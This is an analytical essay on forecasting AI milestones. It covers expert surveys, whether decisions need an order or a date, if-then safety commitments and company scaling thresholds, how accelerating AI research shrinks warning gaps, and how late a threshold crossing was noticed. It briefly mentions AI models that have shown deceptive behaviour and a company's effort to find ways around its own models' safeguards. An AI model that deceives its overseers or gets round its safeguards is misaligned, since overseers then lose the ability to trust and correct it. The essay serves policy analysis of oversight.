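Surveys could ask for the number of years *between* two milestones. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) come close to this in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems could do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median answers were 10, 25 and 50 years. AI must reach the lower thresholds before the higher ones, so only the gaps are informative. They also asked about four events due within about three years, such as the arrival of driverless cars, so that they could check the respondents' forecasting skill fairly soon.

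If forecasters misjudge the pace of progress, their estimates of the gap in years between two milestones will be wrong too. In the robot example, the gap between laundry and cooking starts at 7.4 years and shrinks to about five once the dishwasher arrives early. The ratio of the two waits changes less, though Jørgensen's results suggest that people shouldn't have to state it directly. A gap is most useful to a planner who will wait for the first milestone and then needs to know how much time is left.

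Forecasts can also be conditional on an earlier milestone. A survey could ask, "If a robot can load a dishwasher two years from now, when will one be able to fold laundry?" An answer of about three years would mean that the forecaster attributes the whole surprise to the pace of progress, whereas an answer of about six would mean that they learned nothing about laundry from the dishwasher milestone. This is a good way to check the two-thirds split, which otherwise depends on assumed variances. But if robots take eight years to load a dishwasher, nobody can score the answer. The number of questions also grows quickly.

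*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends making forecasts conditional on factors that decision-makers control, such as the level of investment. Funding changed the order of space milestones after 1969, so a panel that ranked them under two different budgets might have given two different orders.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed asking experts to map which advances depend on which. They call an advance a "canary" if many later ones depend on it, because its arrival gives early warning of them. A map like this explains the order, so critics can challenge each link. It doesn't order advances that don't depend on one another, and experts can be wrong about a link, as Victor Yngve arguably was when he made translation depend on understanding. A canary that doesn't arrive before the event is worse than none, because people will be waiting for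 it.

The Delphi method can improve the answers to any of these questions because forecasters see one another's reasons. But the answers move closer together whether or not the group is right, and RAND's forecast for automated translators was still wrong after four rounds. The students in Steyvers and colleagues' study ranked the items without talking to one another, which is probably part of why their errors cancelled. The organisers should therefore collect the comparisons privately first, let the panel exchange reasons, ask again, and eventually score both rounds.

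### Objections

Shah and colleagues found that people don't compare things by first estimating each one and then sorting the estimates, so asking forecasters for an order can give information that sorting their dates would not. An order leaves out the size of the gaps, though, and the probabilities only partly make up for this. Shah and colleagues suggest trying both methods on a few questions with known answers before choosing. An AI survey could do this by asking half of its respondents for dates and the other half for comparisons, on milestones likely to arrive within a year or two.

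A more serious problem is that forecasters can agree on an order, be very confident and still be wrong. A scale fitted to thousands of respondents would look extremely precise, but that precision only reflects how well we know their opinions. The error for each item should therefore be estimated from past outcomes, not from how much the panel disagrees. Weighting the forecasters can make matters worse. Lee and colleagues' model gives more weight to people whose rankings resemble the group's. It identified the better forecasters well in three of the four prediction tasks, but it would have rated anyone who put publishable mathematics ahead of laundry in 2016 among the worst.

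The 2016 forecasts of 5.6 years for laundry and 43.4 for publishable mathematics also show the danger of using one scale for every field. If item errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives a 99.8% chance that laundry comes first. Adding a separate error for each field, with a standard deviation of 1, lowers this to 90%. That is still a high probability for the wrong order, but it leaves a 10% chance of the other order, which a plan can cover.

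Thurstone's method requires items that differ in how much they have of a single attribute. He also warned that a group's answers may not fit the scale if prejudices about particular features of the items divide its members. "Difficulty for machines" is probably a single attribute among household tasks, or among mathematics problems, but not across both. Each field should therefore have its own scale and its own pace, and the organisers should report comparisons between fields separately, along with how accurate past comparisons of this kind have been.

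Separating the fields completely would also be a mistake, because the same general models ended up doing both language and mathematics. A conditional question across fields, such as "If a program writes a bestselling novel five years early, when will one prove publishable theorems?", would have shown whether the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the two to advance together.

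## Which decisions need an order and which need a date

A panel questioned in this way would give a fairly firm order within each field but very wide date ranges, which is enough for some decisions and nearly useless for others.

| Decision | What it needs from a forecast |
|---|---|
| How much to spend on ways of overseeing AI before letting it do more AI research | Order: will AI automate the research before people can reliably check it? |
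| Whether to give defenders a new hacking model before anyone else | Order: will attackers have the ability before defenders can fix the flaws? |
| Whether to build a power plant for data centres | Date |
| Whether to start a three-year course for a job that AI may take over | Date |
| Which year to set for reviewing a law | Date |
| When to pay extra unemployment benefit | Neither: the government can wait for job losses |
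| Whether to train officials to test AI models | Neither: the skill is useful on any timeline |

The questions about oversight and hacking differ from asking whether computers will master chess or Go first, because decisions based on the forecast can change the order. If a government pays for more oversight because of a forecast that it will come too late, the forecast may turn out to be wrong.

A power company needs to know when demand will grow, not just which technology will come first. If a plant takes five years to build, the company needs a rough estimate of how much electricity data centres will use in five years. Similarly, whether a three-year course repays its fees depends on how many years of work follow it. Lawmakers have more freedom because they can tie a review to an event instead of a year, as long as somebody is responsible for noticing the event.

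The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends sorting decisions in a similar way. Security measures should respond to what models can do before their release, support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, and help for workers can respond to observed job losses. But it adds that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and set up, so only the payments can wait until jobs are lost.

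### If-then commitments

A rule that applies when a capability appears is the clearest use of order without dates. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, described such rules in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. His *if-then commitments* say that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary. Nobody has to forecast when the capability will arrive, so people who expect it in two years or in twenty can agree on the same rule.

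AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies. The automated research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met by "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, if automation is plausibly the cause and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would have to be 81-fold.

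OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, one way to reach the highest threshold for self-improvement is to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a threshold for models that have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

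Anthropic has weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it reached the next level without adequate protections. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It now promises to delay mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

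### How much warning the rule gives

An if-then rule assumes that the warning milestone comes before the danger, so it needs the order to be right. It also assumes that the gap between them, measured in years, is long enough for people to act. That gap shrinks if progress speeds up.

Suppose forecasters expect a warning milestone in two years and the dangerous capability in five, and the protections take 18 months to build, starting at the warning. The forecast leaves three years, twice as long as necessary. If progress is three times as fast, the warning comes after eight months and the danger after 20. The order is right, but the gap is only 12 months, and the protections are six months late.

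The last column of the table adds the item errors from the earlier model, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Pace of progress | Warning | Danger | Gap | Chance that the gap is at least 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 24 months | 60 months | 36 months | 72% |
| 1.3 times as fast | 18 months | 46 months | 28 months | 65% |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 30 months | 18 months | 48% |
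| Three times as fast | 8 months | 20 months | 12 months | 29% |

The chance that the warning comes first is 90% in every row. A forecaster could be right to be confident about the order, and a company that relied on that order could still be caught unprepared more often than not.

These speeds are realistic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. Its central estimate was about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

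Acceleration may also continue after the warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have made researchers' work about ten times faster, since that work is only one of the inputs. She thinks the speed-up could compound as models improve. If progress ran at three times the old rate for six months after the warning and six times from then on, progress that would have taken three years at the old rate would take nine months.

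Thresholds based on the speed of AI research are awkward as warnings because the event that triggers the rule also shortens the time left to obey it. A threshold based on a narrower skill that AI reaches before research speeds up would give more warning, but companies would be more likely to trigger it for no good reason.

Faster progress matters less if AI also speeds up the protective work. If AI tripled the speed of that work too, the protections in the example would take six months and be ready in time. Writing software to monitor models might speed up that much, but passing a law or rebuilding a data centre to keep out spies probably would not.

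The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, required a sixfold safety buffer in effective computing power between the models it tested and the dangerous level. At ninefold growth a year, that is about ten months of progress, or about five if progress were twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer.

### Noticing the warning

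Somebody also has to notice that the warning milestone has arrived. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows how hard this can be by comparing Anthropic's filings for its share sale. On 26 October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November it announced that it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

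The threshold may have been crossed months earlier. METR thinks it plausible that the models of 15 July were already past it, but agrees that their catastrophic risk was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

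If the true date was July, the announcement came almost four months late, which is a third of the gap in the example with progress three times as fast. Anthropic's rule allows the company to act on what it expects as well as what it observes. That is sensible when the measurements lag behind, but it makes a rule that was supposed to work without forecasts depend on one.

Critics doubt that companies will honour the thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the laboratory will move the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects laboratories to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Anthropic changed its definition of the automated research threshold in April and July 2026. The July version excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. This is reasonable,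 since progress need not accelerate in such cases, but it makes the threshold harder to meet.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if-then commitments written in 2020 would have named deceptive behaviour by AI as a reason to pause, and that models have since shown such behaviour. This is a fair point about how standards move, though people in 2020 might also have picked signs that turned out not to matter much. The RAND report advises against automatic trip wires, partly because capabilities are hard to define in advance and experts argue about what they mean when they arrive. It instead recommends triggers that make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or doing more than half of AI research.

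Another way to protect the gap is to lengthen it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. To make up the six months missing in the example, a company would need 13 waits of 14 days or two of 90 days. It would need more if it kept making progress with its older models while it waited.

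### What only a date can do

Budgeting requires dates. Suppose a government needs protections that will cost $600 million. If the danger is three years away, the government must spend $200 million a year, but if it is 15 years away, $40 million a year is enough. The order of the milestones is the same in both cases. Dates also affect which projects are worth starting, since a five-year doctoral programme in AI safety is a poor response to a danger expected in two years.

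The date can be rough. Being late does the damage, so a planner often needs only the early end of the range. In the household-robot example, the median wait for a robot that loads a dishwasher was four years, but the 80% range started at 1.3 years. A company that needs 18 months to prepare, and will accept at most a 10% chance of being too late, has to start immediately. A better median would change its decision only if the early end moved too.

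This reasoning can justify too much, because almost any danger has some small chance of arriving soon. The RAND report warns that acting too early can impose rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, limit useful defensive tools, and prevent research without anyone noticing the loss. These harms are harder to see than an accident. The report suggests starting with work that is useful on any timeline, such as testing models and hiring technical staff, and stating which policies make sense only if powerful AI is near.

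### Dated forecasts in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have used dates to make requests of government and to plan their own work. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

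Anthropic also sets dates for its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal of finding ways around its models' safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The goal was due on 1 January 2027, and the company finished it on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a policy framework on the pace of AI development is due next. So although Anthropic's policy rests on thresholds, the company still uses dates for the preparations that have to be ready when a threshold is crossed.

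Governments have mostly used dates for building projects and thresholds for safety. In April 2025 the US Department of Energy named 16 federal sites for possible AI data centres and aimed to have some running by the end of 2027. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. According to the RAND report, decision-makers have generally made too little use of forecasts, because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change it.

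Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. The RAND report cites Moore's law, which chip companies turned into a shared schedule because each feared falling behind. A laboratory that announces a date for automated research may have the same effect on its rivals, and a government that builds power stations for that date makes the date easier to meet.

Some critics think the companies' forecasts serve their own interests. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". Giansiracusa, another sceptic quoted there, thinks AI writing more code shows only that it is helpful. METR's later finding is better evidence than the amount of code because it measures how fast the models themselves improved. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR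 found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgment.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the race is dangerous but objects to letting its current leader decide how fast it should go. That objection applies to forecasts too. Zinner points out that Anthropic's November 2026 announcement doesn't specify which future models it refers to, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.
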